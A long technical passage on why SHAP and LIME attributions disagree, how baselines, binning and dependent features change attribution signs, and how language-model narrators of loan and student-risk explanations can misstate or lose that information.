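SHAP and LIME can give the same feature opposite signs for the same applicant even if neither method makes a mistake. In the simple loan formula, the applicant has an income of 40 thousand and the baseline is 60 thousand. SHAP gives income +0.20, because an income 20 thousand below the baseline adds 0.20 to the risk. LIME describes the model's slope around the applicant. If it works with raw incomes, it gives −0.01 per thousand, because each extra thousand of income lowers the risk by 0.01.

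A faithful narrator would write one of these sentences, depending on which attribution it received:

> Income raised the risk.
>
> Income lowers the risk.

Both sentences are true. The one based on SHAP compares the applicant with the baseline, and the one based on LIME describes what happens as income grows. A reader who saw both without knowing their sources would probably conclude that one was wrong.

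The raw numbers look just as contradictory. As Patel points out, the LIME library reports the slope per standard deviation of the training data when it uses raw features. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20 thousand, LIME prints −0.20 for income and SHAP prints +0.20.

The verb's tense also matters. Given SHAP's +0.20, a narrator can correctly write that income "raised" this applicant's risk, but not that income "raises" it. Sarpong and Commey report a similar mistake in published papers, which claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution. By that logic, an extra thousand of income would add 0.20 to this applicant's risk, when it subtracts 0.01.

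The two methods can also give different main reasons and both be correct. Suppose another applicant has an income of 56 thousand and wants a loan of 20 thousand. SHAP ranks the loan first, with +0.10 for the loan and +0.04 for income. If loans have a standard deviation of 5 thousand, LIME ranks income first, with −0.20 for income and +0.05 for the loan. The loan accounts for more of this applicant's distance from the baseline, but a typical difference in income changes the risk more than a typical difference in loan size does.

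### How binning changes the sign

By default, the LIME library sorts incomes into four bins with equal numbers of people and estimates the effect of being in the applicant's bin rather than another. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove that for a linear model, when LIME has enough samples, the coefficient is the model's slope times the difference between the mean of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins' means.

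Suppose the four income bins have means of 35, 53, 67 and 85. An applicant with an income of 40 is in the lowest bin, and the other three means average 68.3. LIME's coefficient is −0.01 × (35 − 68.3) = +0.33, which has the same sign as the SHAP value. One software setting therefore determines whether LIME contradicts SHAP about this applicant.

Binning also removes detail, because everyone in the same bins gets the same explanation. If the lowest bin ends at 46.5, LIME gives applicants with incomes of 20 and 46 the same +0.33, while SHAP gives them +0.40 and +0.14. An applicant with an income of 47 falls into the next bin and gets only +0.09 from LIME, although SHAP's value hardly changes between 46 and 47.

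### Different questions or an error

Disagreement between SHAP and LIME is evidence of an error only if both methods are meant to compute the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure for checking this. The user first confirms that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and how they represent a missing feature. Finally, the user reruns each method with a larger sample to see how much of the difference is approximation error, and counts only the remainder as real disagreement.

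In the loan example, the user can explain the opposite signs at the step of the procedure that compares baselines, because a SHAP value is measured against a baseline and LIME's slope doesn't have one. More sampling would not make +0.20 and −0.01 agree.

LIME and SHAP can disagree even when their baselines match. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME, Kernel SHAP and six other methods all fit a simple model to the underlying model's behaviour in some neighbourhood of the input. The form of LIME it analyses switches features on and off, as Kernel SHAP does, and differs from Kernel SHAP only in how much weight it gives each combination.

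The weights matter when features interact. When the loan formula includes a penalty for a low income combined with a large loan, SHAP splits the penalty between the two features, giving income +0.25 and the loan +0.15. Suppose LIME switches the same two features to their baseline values but gives almost no weight to the copy in which both have changed. It then gives income +0.30 and the loan +0.20, because changing either one removes the whole penalty. Each number is correct for changing that feature alone, but they add up to 0.50, while the gap in risk is only 0.40.

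Han and colleagues prove that an explanation that fits one neighbourhood well always fits some other neighbourhood badly, unless the underlying model is as simple as the explanation. It is therefore futile to look for the best explanation without first choosing a neighbourhood. The choice can even change the sign of a coefficient. When Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a model of wine quality, one coefficient went from negative to positive as they widened the neighbourhood.

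*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge et al., 2026) traces disagreement to interactions between features in the model and dependence between features in the data. Its method divides the data into regions where these effects are small, so that different explanations agree more closely. In the loan example, everyone with an income under 50 and a loan over 15 pays the penalty. Within that group the penalty is constant, so there is no effect for the methods to divide differently between income and loan size.

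However, this approach would not reconcile the two sentences about income. The simple formula has no interactions, and SHAP and LIME give opposite signs even if income and loan size are unrelated. *GRANITE* covers methods that measure how the output changes when some features are hidden, but a slope is a different kind of quantity.

### The disagreement problem

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods disagree in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

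All but one of the 25 thought that the sizes of the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order and with what signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. For example, suppose SHAP's top three features are income (+), loan (+) and age (−), while LIME's are income (−), age (−) and existing debts (+). Four of the measures work as follows:

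| Measure | Features it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | In both lists at the same rank | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | In both lists with the same sign | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists with the same rank and sign | 0 of 3 |

The other two measures compare how the methods order any set of features the user cares about. One is a rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

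They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. The data covered 4,937 criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. They increased the sample sizes until the attributions stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

The methods often disagreed. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, so they tended to rank the features in opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the German loan data, which has 20 features compared with seven in COMPAS. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

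Some of the pattern fits the loan example well. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The first pair returns slopes, while the second multiplies slopes by a value or a distance from a baseline, so the two pairs measure different things.

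On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP switched the same regions on and off, and their attributions had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a sign agreement of 0.92. But methods that perturb the input in similar ways don't always produce similar attributions. On news articles, both methods hid words, yet Kernel SHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were only about 0.2 to 0.4.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may lead different methods to produce different false explanations. That is possible, but their measures can't show it because they compare attributions with one another, not with the model. Two correct answers to different questions would also count as a disagreement.

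Agreement on average is also weak evidence of agreement on single cases, which are what narrations explain. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed well on features' average importance but often ranked them differently for individual people. On income data, LIME consistently ranked marital status and sex higher than SHAP did, while SHAP tended to put more weight on race and occupation. Whether a narrator that receives only the top few features mentions a person's sex or race could therefore depend on which method its developers picked.

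### How practitioners choose between methods

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. When participants thought the explanations disagreed, they could choose one or answer that it depends. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient times Input in 7.0%.

Their reasons were mostly about the methods' reputations. In 33% of cases they cited a method's theory or how recently its paper was published, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP were the usual choice for tabular data. In another 32%, they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition.

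A developer who chooses between attributions by intuition may reject a correct one because it looks wrong, as in the example of the pupils' past failures. The narrator then receives an attribution that the developer chose because it sounded sensible.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small and from 2022, so the exact proportions may not hold today.

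A lender might also choose an explanation dishonestly. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024) warns that a malicious developer can pick whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. If a language model then narrated that explanation faithfully, the applicant would still not learn that another method had given a different reason.

### How binning a feature moves each method

A lender can also change an attribution by recording a feature differently, without changing the method. In November 2026, Patel published a test of this with the income predictor described earlier. Patel did not change the trained model, but sorted ages into three, five or ten bins and gave the model the midpoint of each person's bin instead of their real age. The bins had either equal widths or equal numbers of people, which made six versions to compare with the original.

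SHAP's attribution to age changed by more than its own rerun noise in all six versions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. LIME's did so in only two, both with three bins. (Patel had turned off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have hidden the effect.)

The model's predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but 45% to 94% had a large change in SHAP's value for age while their class stayed the same. A developer who checked only that the model still worked would miss this. The order of the features changed much less, and the top three usually stayed the same. A narration that only names the main features would therefore read much as before, but one that describes how much age mattered could be noticeably different.

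The disagreement between SHAP and LIME does not show that LIME is more reliable. Suppose the lender in the loan example sorts incomes into bands of 20 thousand, so that an income of 40 enters the formula as 50. The applicant's risk falls from 0.6 to 0.5. If the average income in the background data stays at 60, SHAP's value for income correctly falls from +0.20 to +0.10, because the model now receives a higher income. LIME, fitting a straight line across several bands, would still find a slope of about −0.01.

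Patel proves that, for SHAP, binning age gives the same result as explaining the original model for a person with the rounded age, using background data with rounded ages. SHAP's values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so they must change when the prediction does. In LIME, the constant term of the regression can change instead. LIME may also smooth over the steps between bins, or its sampling noise may hide a real change. Patel's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and it covers only one feature of one model.

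### A credit scorer that averages the two

In August 2026, Pratama and Tseng described a credit-risk system that combines SHAP and LIME and gives the result to a narrator. Its underlying model merges the predictions of four tree-based models and a neural network. They trained this model on public data about 32,581 loans, which they converted into 17 features.

Averaging each feature's importance over 100 applicants for SHAP and 50 for LIME gave two rankings of the 17 features. The two top tens had eight features in common, but two random lists of ten would share about six. The top threes had only one feature in common, and LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

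For the eight shared features, Kendall's rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was 0.43, which means that the two methods put 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and eight in opposite orders. With so few features, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

Both methods could be right about home ownership. Suppose 10% of applicants own a home and owning one lowers the risk by 0.20. LIME compares owners with non-owners, so it can report an effect of size 0.20 for everyone. SHAP compares each applicant with the average, and most applicants are close to it, so SHAP gives owners −0.18 and non-owners +0.02. The average size of the SHAP values is only 0.036. Pratama and Tseng did not test whether this explains their result or measure how much either method's ranking changed between reruns, so their figures don't show how much of the disagreement is error.

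### Why the average is not a consensus

Pratama and Tseng's system rescaled each method's scores to a common range and averaged them, on the theory that this would cancel out the quirks of each method. They conclude that the resulting ranking was "not the consensus of anything". A small example shows why. Suppose the largest score from each method becomes 1 and the smallest becomes 0:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME | Average |
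|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Loan | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Home ownership | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Both methods rank the loan second, but their average ranks it first. A narrator that called the loan the main reason would be faithful to the averaged attribution it received but would contradict both methods.

The average also depends on features outside the comparison. Suppose the model has a fourth feature, existing debts, with a SHAP score twice income's and the lowest LIME score. Rescaling now gives debts a SHAP score of 1.0 and reduces income's to 0.5. Income's average drops to 0.25 while home ownership's stays at 0.50, so the two are no longer tied, even though their raw SHAP and LIME scores have not changed.

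Averaging is worse when the signs conflict. In the loan example, the average of SHAP's +0.20 and LIME's −0.20 is zero, which wrongly suggests that income is irrelevant. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives a similar example with three methods, where two give a feature the value v and the other gives it −2v. It proposes combining rankings based on absolute size and adding a penalty when the signs conflict. This keeps the feature in the list, but it treats the conflict as a symptom of instability, which is absent in the loan example.

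Averaging several runs of one method with the same settings makes sense because the runs all estimate the same quantity, so their random errors tend to cancel. SHAP and LIME usually estimate different quantities, so the average of their scores may not be a correct value for either quantity, even when both scores are correct.

Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the sets of top features instead, by taking either their intersection or their union. This avoids inventing a ranking but leaves the narrator with no order to report. A narration could also state that the methods disagree.

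### What the narrator did with the average

The system passed only the four features with the largest averaged scores to the narrator, phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft language model from 2023. The prompt gave each feature's direction both in words and as a signed number.

Pratama and Tseng then checked one narration. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model gave a 94% probability of default. These are the averaged impacts and the narrator's account of them:

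| Feature | Impact | Narration |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raised the risk |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raised the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raised the risk |

Three of the four directions in the narration were opposite to those in the attribution. The narration also left out the loan amount, which had almost three times the impact of any other feature. The loan was as large as the applicant's annual income, an obvious reason for concern, but in the narration the factor that set the case apart was the venture purpose.

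Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks that would have caught this. The narration must mention only features in the prompt, match their directions, and include the largest contribution. If a narration fails, the system should use a fixed template instead. In principle, the checks don't need a second language model, but someone still has to turn free prose into a list of features and directions.

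### How much one failure shows

As Pratama and Tseng note, one unfaithful narration proves that careful prompting doesn't guarantee faithfulness, but we can't tell from it how often such failures happen. The model that wrote the narration was also very small and nearly three years old. The best narrators in the 2026 tests described earlier rarely got a sign wrong, so this failure is weak evidence of how a current leading model would respond to the same prompt.

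The three reversed signs may not all be the same kind of error. Age was not among the four features given to the narrator as drivers, and judging by the sizes of the impacts, income may not have been either. If so, the narrator generated those two reasons from the applicant's profile rather than reversing signs it was given. The narration is unfaithful either way, but the remedy could differ.

Pratama and Tseng link the failure to unstable signs in the attribution. Income had its more common sign for only 53 of the 100 applicants, which they compare to a coin flip. However, this figure measures variation across applicants, not across reruns for the same applicant. In the simple loan formula, SHAP gives income a positive value for everyone below the baseline and a negative one for everyone above it. If about half the applicants are on each side, the more common sign will appear for close to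 50% of them, even though every value is exact and repeatable.

Their other explanations are that general assumptions about credit overrode the narrator's prompt, and that the system never checked its output. The override is plausible, since narrators in other experiments also changed signs that looked odd. But Pratama and Tseng did not test it, for example by trying another narrator or by giving phi-2 an attribution that matched common sense.

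There is also no evidence that the disagreement between SHAP and LIME caused the reversals. The prompt contained one direction for each driver, which a narrator could have copied. A perfect narrator's output would have passed all three checks and still described an average that neither method had produced.

### When a faithful account leaves out prior defaults

Pratama and Tseng found another problem that better narration would not solve. Their data includes the lender's grade for each loan, from A to G, and a flag for whether the applicant has defaulted before. The flag was among the strongest predictors in a simple linear model, but it ranked sixteenth of the 17 features by SHAP value in the combined model.

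The loan's grade already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the flag for prior defaults adds little information once the model has the grade. An accurate SHAP attribution therefore gives the flag a value near zero, and a faithful narrator leaves it out. The applicant reads that the grade raised the risk, but not that an old default may have lowered the grade.

A conditional version of SHAP would include the default in its explanation. The usual version replaces missing features with values from the background data, regardless of the other features, while the conditional version uses only values that are realistic given the features that are present. The two agree if the features are independent, but Sarpong and Commey warn that they can contradict each other when features are closely related, as they often are in credit data.

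Suppose a model adds 0.30 to the risk for a bad grade and nothing for the past-default flag. One applicant in five has a past default, and exactly those applicants have a bad grade, so the average addition is 0.06. An applicant with a default is therefore 0.24 above the average. The usual version of SHAP gives the grade +0.24 and the flag zero. In the conditional version, knowing about the default reveals the bad grade, so the two features split the 0.24 equally, at +0.12 each.

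The conditional attribution would lead the narrator to mention the default, which is useful to someone who wants to know how their history affected the decision. But the attribution also gives credit to a feature this model never uses. If the applicant had the default removed from the record and the lender kept the old grade, the risk score would not change.

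## Dependence on the baseline

Even an exact attribution method can give opposite answers about the same model and applicant, because someone has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. In the simple loan example, the baseline has been the lender's average applicant. Suppose the lender uses the average applicant for the same loan product instead, and the product attracts people with lower incomes who want larger loans:

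| | Average applicant | Average applicant for the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline income | 60 | 30 |
| Baseline loan | 10 | 25 |
| Baseline risk | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Our applicant's risk | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Attribution to income | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Attribution to loan | +0.10 | −0.05 |

Income has gone from the main cause of risk to the main protection against it. A faithful narrator would write one of these, depending on the column:

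> The main reason for the high risk score is the applicant's income of 40,000.
>
> The main reason for the low risk score is the applicant's income of 40,000.

The two sentences contradict each other only because they leave out the comparison. Here they are with it restored:

> Compared with the average applicant, this person earns less, which is the main reason for the higher risk score.
>
> Compared with the average applicant for this product, this person earns more, which is the main reason for the lower risk score.

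Both are now true, and a reader can believe them both. Even "high" and "low" depend on the comparison, since 0.60 is high compared with 0.30 but low compared with 0.75.

### Single references and their blind spots

The simplest baseline is one reference input, such as the average applicant or a row of zeros. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give an example of how a baseline of zeros can produce a misleading attribution. A medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient has a blood sugar of zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's accumulated slope by its distance from the baseline. That distance is zero for the patient's blood sugar, so it gets no importance, although a level of zero would be fatal.

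In the loan formula, too, an applicant who earns exactly the average income of 60 gets an attribution of zero for income when the baseline is the average applicant. A narrator that receives only the largest contributions would not mention income, even though it affects this applicant's risk as strongly as anyone else's.

Sturmfels and colleagues showed the effect on a network that classifies photographs. With a black image as the baseline, black pixels get no importance even if they are part of the object, such as the dark parts of a killer whale. Any other single colour has the same problem. They also tried four replacements. The image furthest from the original still contains a lot of information about it, and a blurred copy gives more importance to fine detail. The other two were random noise, which gives no importance to any pixel it happens to match. Their maps plot the absolute size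 of each attribution, so they are evidence that importance changes with the baseline, but not that attributions change sign.

### Averaging over background data

SHAP usually compares the input with many background rows and averages the results. This removes the accidental blind spots of a single row, but as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the user must still choose a distribution instead of a single baseline. The lender in the loan example would have to decide whether to draw the rows from all applicants or only from those who want the same product.

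Averaging over people can also give a different result from comparing with an average person. The two agree for the simple loan formula because it is linear, but they can differ once we add the penalty of 0.10 for an income under 50 and a loan over 15. With the penalty, our applicant's risk is 0.70. If the background is two people who both want a loan of 20, with incomes of 45 and 59, their risks are 0.65 and 0.41. These average 0.53, so income gets +0.17. If the lender instead merges them into one person with an income of 52, whose risk is 0.48, income gets +0.22. The results differ because the penalty applies to the person with an income of 45 but not to the merged person.

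Clustered backgrounds do this kind of merging on a larger scale. The software sorts the background data into groups of similar rows and replaces each group with its centre, weighted by the group's size. This makes SHAP steadier from run to run but changes the quantity it estimates. Hwang and colleagues compared attributions from several kinds of background with a reference that used the whole training set. On the Give Me Some Credit data, attributions from clustered backgrounds were roughly three to eight times as far from the reference as those from 100 random rows. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference's in 89% of comparisons with clustered backgrounds and 6% with random rows.

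A lender that chose clustering to make its explanations repeatable would get nearly the same narrative every time, but the main reasons in it would usually differ from those the full data would give.

A developer can also choose a baseline without noticing. According to SHAP's documentation, TreeSHAP uses the training counts stored in the trees if the developer doesn't supply background rows. Leaving out that argument therefore changes both the baseline and how the method handles features that depend on each other.

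### Filling in related features

That second change matters when features are related. As in the example of the prior default, a method can fill in a hidden feature independently of the known ones or only with values that match them, and this choice can reverse the sign of an attribution.

Suppose half of the lender's applicants earn 30 and want a loan of 10, and the other half earn 90 and want 30. The simple loan formula gives them risks of 0.60 and 0.20, so the average is 0.40. For an applicant with an income of 30 and a loan of 10, these are the average risks when the method knows only some of the features:

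| Known features | Filled in independently | Filled in to match |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Income only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Loan only | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Averaged over the two orders of adding features, the attributions are +0.30 for income and −0.10 for the loan with independent filling, and +0.10 for each with matched filling. Both pairs use the same population and add up to the same gap of 0.20, but the small loan lowers the risk with independent filling and raises it with matched filling.

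The −0.10 reflects the formula, in which a smaller loan means less risk. The +0.10 reflects what can be inferred from the loan size, because in this population anyone who wants a small loan has a low income. An applicant who read that the small loan had raised the risk might ask for a larger one, and the formula would then give a higher risk.

So independent filling looks like the better choice for someone who wants to change their score, but to get the 0.70, the method had to score an applicant who doesn't exist, with an income of 30 and a loan of 30. A simple formula can handle that, but a model trained on real applicants has to extrapolate. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this, in which a developer trains a model that discriminates against real people but not against the artificial ones that SHAP and LIME create.

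Matched filling avoids artificial people, but it requires estimating how each missing feature depends on the known ones, usually with another model that needs its own checks. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using independent filling by default and discussing the matched version where features are structurally connected. They also report a theorem that, for some models with two perfectly correlated features, the Shapley values from the two versions can differ by any factor. A report of "the Shapley value" for income is therefore incomplete unless it includes how the method filled in missing features.

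### Defect or correct behaviour

Some researchers treat dependence on the baseline as a defect to remove. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, reasonably want the sign of an attribution to always show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction. If a model uses the size of a brain region to detect Alzheimer's disease, a doctor should be able to tell from the sign whether a larger region points towards health. The loan example fails this test because the sign of income's attribution depends on the baseline, even though more income always lowers the risk.

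Morasso and colleagues put the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model's output favors neither outcome. This narrows the choice but still leaves more than one possible baseline. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 0.45. Someone with an income of 55 and a loan of 20 is on the boundary, and against that baseline the whole excess risk of 0.15 is attributed to our applicant's income. Someone with an income of 40 and a loan of 5 is also on the boundary, but against that baseline all of it is attributed to the loan. Morasso and colleagues therefore need a further criterion to pick one point for each input. They tested their method only on synthetic data.

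*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) avoids choosing a reference input by using a reference prediction instead, one that gives every class the same probability. The method changes the original image step by step to move the model's prediction towards this reference, and adds up the slopes along the way. Across six image classifiers, it did clearly better than existing methods on one of several measures of attribution quality.

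But there is still a choice to make, as Martino and Tschiatschek write that other reference predictions may suit other problems, such as one that favours a chosen alternative class. The attributions also add up to the difference between the original image and the image where the path ended. That image would be much harder for a narrator to describe than an average applicant would be.

Sarpong and Commey take the opposite position. They argue that a baseline is a modelling choice and that different baselines correspond to different questions, so the answers should differ. In their view, dependence on the baseline is a failure only if a researcher doesn't state which baseline they used, or presents a baseline-dependent result as canonical. Otherwise, they consider it the correct behaviour of the method.

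Income does account for a rise of 0.20 from one baseline and a fall of 0.10 from the other, so a method that gave the same number for both would be wrong about at least one of them. Attempts to remove the dependence on the baseline also involve choosing a comparison somewhere else.

Their two conditions are too lenient, though. A hospital could state that its baseline was a blood sugar of zero and claim nothing beyond that comparison, and the explanation would still be useless. The baseline also has to suit the reader's question. A refused applicant probably wants a comparison with people the lender approved, while a manager who wonders why one product has so many risky customers needs a comparison with other products.

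Who can read the statement also matters. Sarpong and Commey wrote their reporting checklist for researchers, who would put the baseline in a paper, but a loan applicant sees only the narration.

### Where a missing baseline gets lost

A language model might narrate the +0.20 as "The main reason for the high risk score is the applicant's income". The attribution is exactly right with the average applicant as the baseline, and the narration is faithful by the usual measures because the sign, rank and value all match. The reader can still come away with a false belief, such as that the applicant's income is low for this product.

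Where the baseline was lost depends on what the narrator's prompt contained. If the prompt specified the average applicant as the baseline and the narrator left this out, the narration is an incomplete account of its source and could be marked down under a stricter score. If the prompt contained only the signed numbers, the baseline was lost between the two layers, when someone turned the attribution method's output into a prompt.

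The second case seems common. In the introductory example for xains, a Python library for turning attributions into narratives, the narrator receives a loan applicant's details, a predicted default probability of 80% and three contributions: +0.37 for the ratio of debt to income, −0.21 for salary and −0.12 for age. The example includes no baseline. The narration calls the salary of 52,000 euros and the "relatively young age of 29" protective, without specifying relative to whom. The library's checks give it a perfect 1.0 for sign, value and rank.

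The numbers are probably invented, but they show how much a baseline can matter. The three contributions add up to +0.04. If they are SHAP values for the probability, and the model has no other features, the baseline default probability must be 76%. The attribution would then explain why this applicant is slightly riskier than a very risky reference. But the narration describes a debt burden that outweighs the applicant's strengths, which a reader would take as an explanation of the whole 80%.

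Developers could include at least part of the missing information in the prompt. SHAP's tree explainer already stores the average prediction for the baseline with the attributions, so adding it would require no further computation.

### Two comparison groups in one prompt

A prompt can also include a comparison that differs from the baseline used to compute the attributions. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, the prompt lists the person's feature values next to the average or distribution among people the model would have accepted. Earlier prompts used averages for the whole dataset, but the researchers considered the accepted group more relevant. They also ask the narrator to include these comparisons where doing so makes the explanation clearer.

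The prompt describes a SHAP value as how much a feature influenced the prediction, and in which direction, but doesn't name a baseline. A narrator would naturally assume that every comparison is with the accepted group. In the loan narration quoted earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tells the applicant that 48 months is far longer than the average of about 18 among approved applicants, then calls the loan's length the strongest driver of the refusal.

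The paper names TreeSHAP as the attribution method but doesn't specify a background. Neither of the usual options, training data or the counts stored in the trees, would compare a person only with accepted applicants. The researchers could have supplied accepted applicants as the background rows, but one of their results makes this unlikely.

For a third of the students in remedial classes, the top three SHAP values all pointed towards passing. The researchers had set the threshold at a 10% risk of failing, and 100 of the 130 students in the test data exceeded it. If the baseline had been the accepted students, whose risks were all under 10%, the SHAP values for every student over the threshold would have added up to a positive number. The top three could still all be negative if many small positive values outweighed them, but it would be strange for that to happen in a third of cases.

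The pattern makes sense if the baseline was students in general. A student with a risk of 15% would be over the threshold but could easily be below the average risk. The SHAP values would then mostly reflect what made this student *less* likely to fail than others, while the language model's task was to explain why the student had to take remedial classes. This may be why both Mistral models invented past difficulties for students who had none.

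The loan formula shows how the mismatch can confuse a reader. Suppose all applicants have an average income of 60 and an average loan of 10, while approved applicants average 75 and 9. A refused applicant earns 65 and wants 30. Against all applicants, income gets −0.05 and the loan +0.20. A narrator with these SHAP values and the approved group's averages might write:

> Your income of 65,000 worked in your favour. Approved applicants earn 75,000 on average.

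Each sentence is correct, but together they make little sense, because the applicant earns less than the people who succeeded. A narrator might write that income counted against the applicant to make the story coherent. That would be true of the comparison with approved applicants, where income gets +0.10, but it would lose marks for sign accuracy, while the incoherent version would score 100%.

The scoring method in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* can't detect whether the comparison in the prose matches the comparison in the numbers, because its extractor has instructions to record only the person's own values and never to mistake a group's average for one of them. These instructions are sensible for measuring value accuracy.

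The lender could fix the mismatch by giving the narrator the averages of the background data that SHAP used, or by running SHAP with approved applicants as the background. For the students, the second option would guarantee that at least one feature had a positive value, so the narrator would have a real reason to report if the prompt included that feature.

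## What a narration can say about its own source

A narrator can't determine from one SHAP table whether another run would have changed the numbers, whether LIME would have produced conflicting results, or whether the baseline suits the reader. In the sample prompt in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, for example, a football team's goals have a SHAP value of 0.135 and its attempts have −0.120. Goals reliably rank first if those values vary by 0.001 between runs, but the ranking is close to random if they vary by 0.05. Nothing in the prompt indicates how much they vary.

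Instructing the narrator to report uncertainty would only make it guess, so the system around it has to compute the missing information and put it in the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues state that their chat assistant doesn't select or validate the explanation methods whose output it narrates.

The loan formula can show what a narrator could do with better information. Suppose an applicant has an income of 56,000 and wants a loan of 13,000, which gives a risk of 0.8 − 0.56 + 0.13 = 0.37. The average applicant has an income of 60,000, a loan of 10,000 and a risk of 0.30. Measured against that average, the exact SHAP values are +0.04 for income and +0.03 for the loan. An ordinary narration might read:

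> The main reason for the applicant's risk score is an income of 56,000, since a modest income leaves less room for repayments. The requested loan of 13,000 also raised the risk.

### Naming the comparison

The cheapest improvement is to give the narrator the baseline and the name of the method, which takes no extra computation:

> The model gives this applicant a risk score of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the average applicant. According to SHAP, the main reason for the difference is the applicant's income of 56,000, against an average of 60,000. The requested loan of 13,000, against an average of 10,000, also raised the score.

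The reader can now see that the applicant is close to average and that the whole explanation is about a difference of 0.07. The remark about room for repayments is gone because the attribution didn't include it.

Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, show that narrations can follow this pattern. Their narrations describe how much a student would benefit from advanced mathematics courses, and the sample narration opens by comparing the student's predicted benefit with the average. Pan, Meng and Suk also limit the reasons a narration can add to a short list of phrases derived from the fitted model, for example that lower mathematics achievement is associated with larger benefits. A lender's list could include "lower incomes go with higher risk scores", which is a fact about the model, but not "a modest income leaves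 less room for repayments".

Most applicants won't know what "SHAP" means, but an adviser or a regulator who sees the word will know what to ask for. They would also need a fuller record, and the ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey is a good start, though they offer it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. In their one-paragraph example for a credit model, they list the output (the probability of default), the 14 features, the baseline (1,000 rows from the training data) and the method (TreeSHAP), and they warn that income is correlated with the debt-to-income ratio. They also claim that there is no sampling error, which is true only for those 1,000 rows.

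Stating a baseline still doesn't make it the right one for the reader's question.

### Keeping only what survives a rerun

Now suppose the lender computes SHAP with 100 random background rows. As in the earlier example of instability, income raises the applicant's risk in about 98% of runs but outranks the loan in only 69%. The loan raises the risk in practically all of them. If the lender's rule is to assert only what holds in at least 95% of runs, the narrator can keep both directions but not the ranking:

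> The model gives this applicant a risk score of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the average applicant. According to SHAP, the applicant's below-average income of 56,000 and above-average loan of 13,000 both raised the score.

A handful of runs is too few for such a rule. With 25 background rows, income has the right sign in only 84% of runs, yet five runs would all have the right sign 42% of the time (0.84⁵). With twenty runs, that falls to 3%. Hwang and colleagues' experiment implies roughly ten seconds per run, so 20 runs take a little over three minutes per applicant. That is practical for one refused applicant but not for a whole loan book.

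The rule can also be too strict. SHAP averages over background rows, so the mean of 20 runs with 100 rows each is the attribution for 2,000 rows. That mean would put income first more than 98% of the time, so the lender could then state the ranking. But a gap of 0.01 between two features hardly justifies calling one the main reason, so a sensible rule would also require a minimum gap. Credible intervals could replace some of the reruns if they covered the choice of background rows.

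*NEURON* resampled SHAP 30 times and could have used those runs to decide which directions the prose should state. But reruns reveal only random variation, so they would not detect an unsuitable baseline.

### Explaining why two methods differ

Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, want language models to play devil's advocate and challenge explanations instead of merely translating them. They would replace the usual opening of the prompt, "You are a helpful XAI assistant", with one telling the model to be a helpful adversary that promotes scepticism. In one of their seven suggested strategies, the model reports that LIME and SHAP favour different features and gives possible reasons. In another, it warns that SHAP assumes independent features and shows where that assumption may fail.

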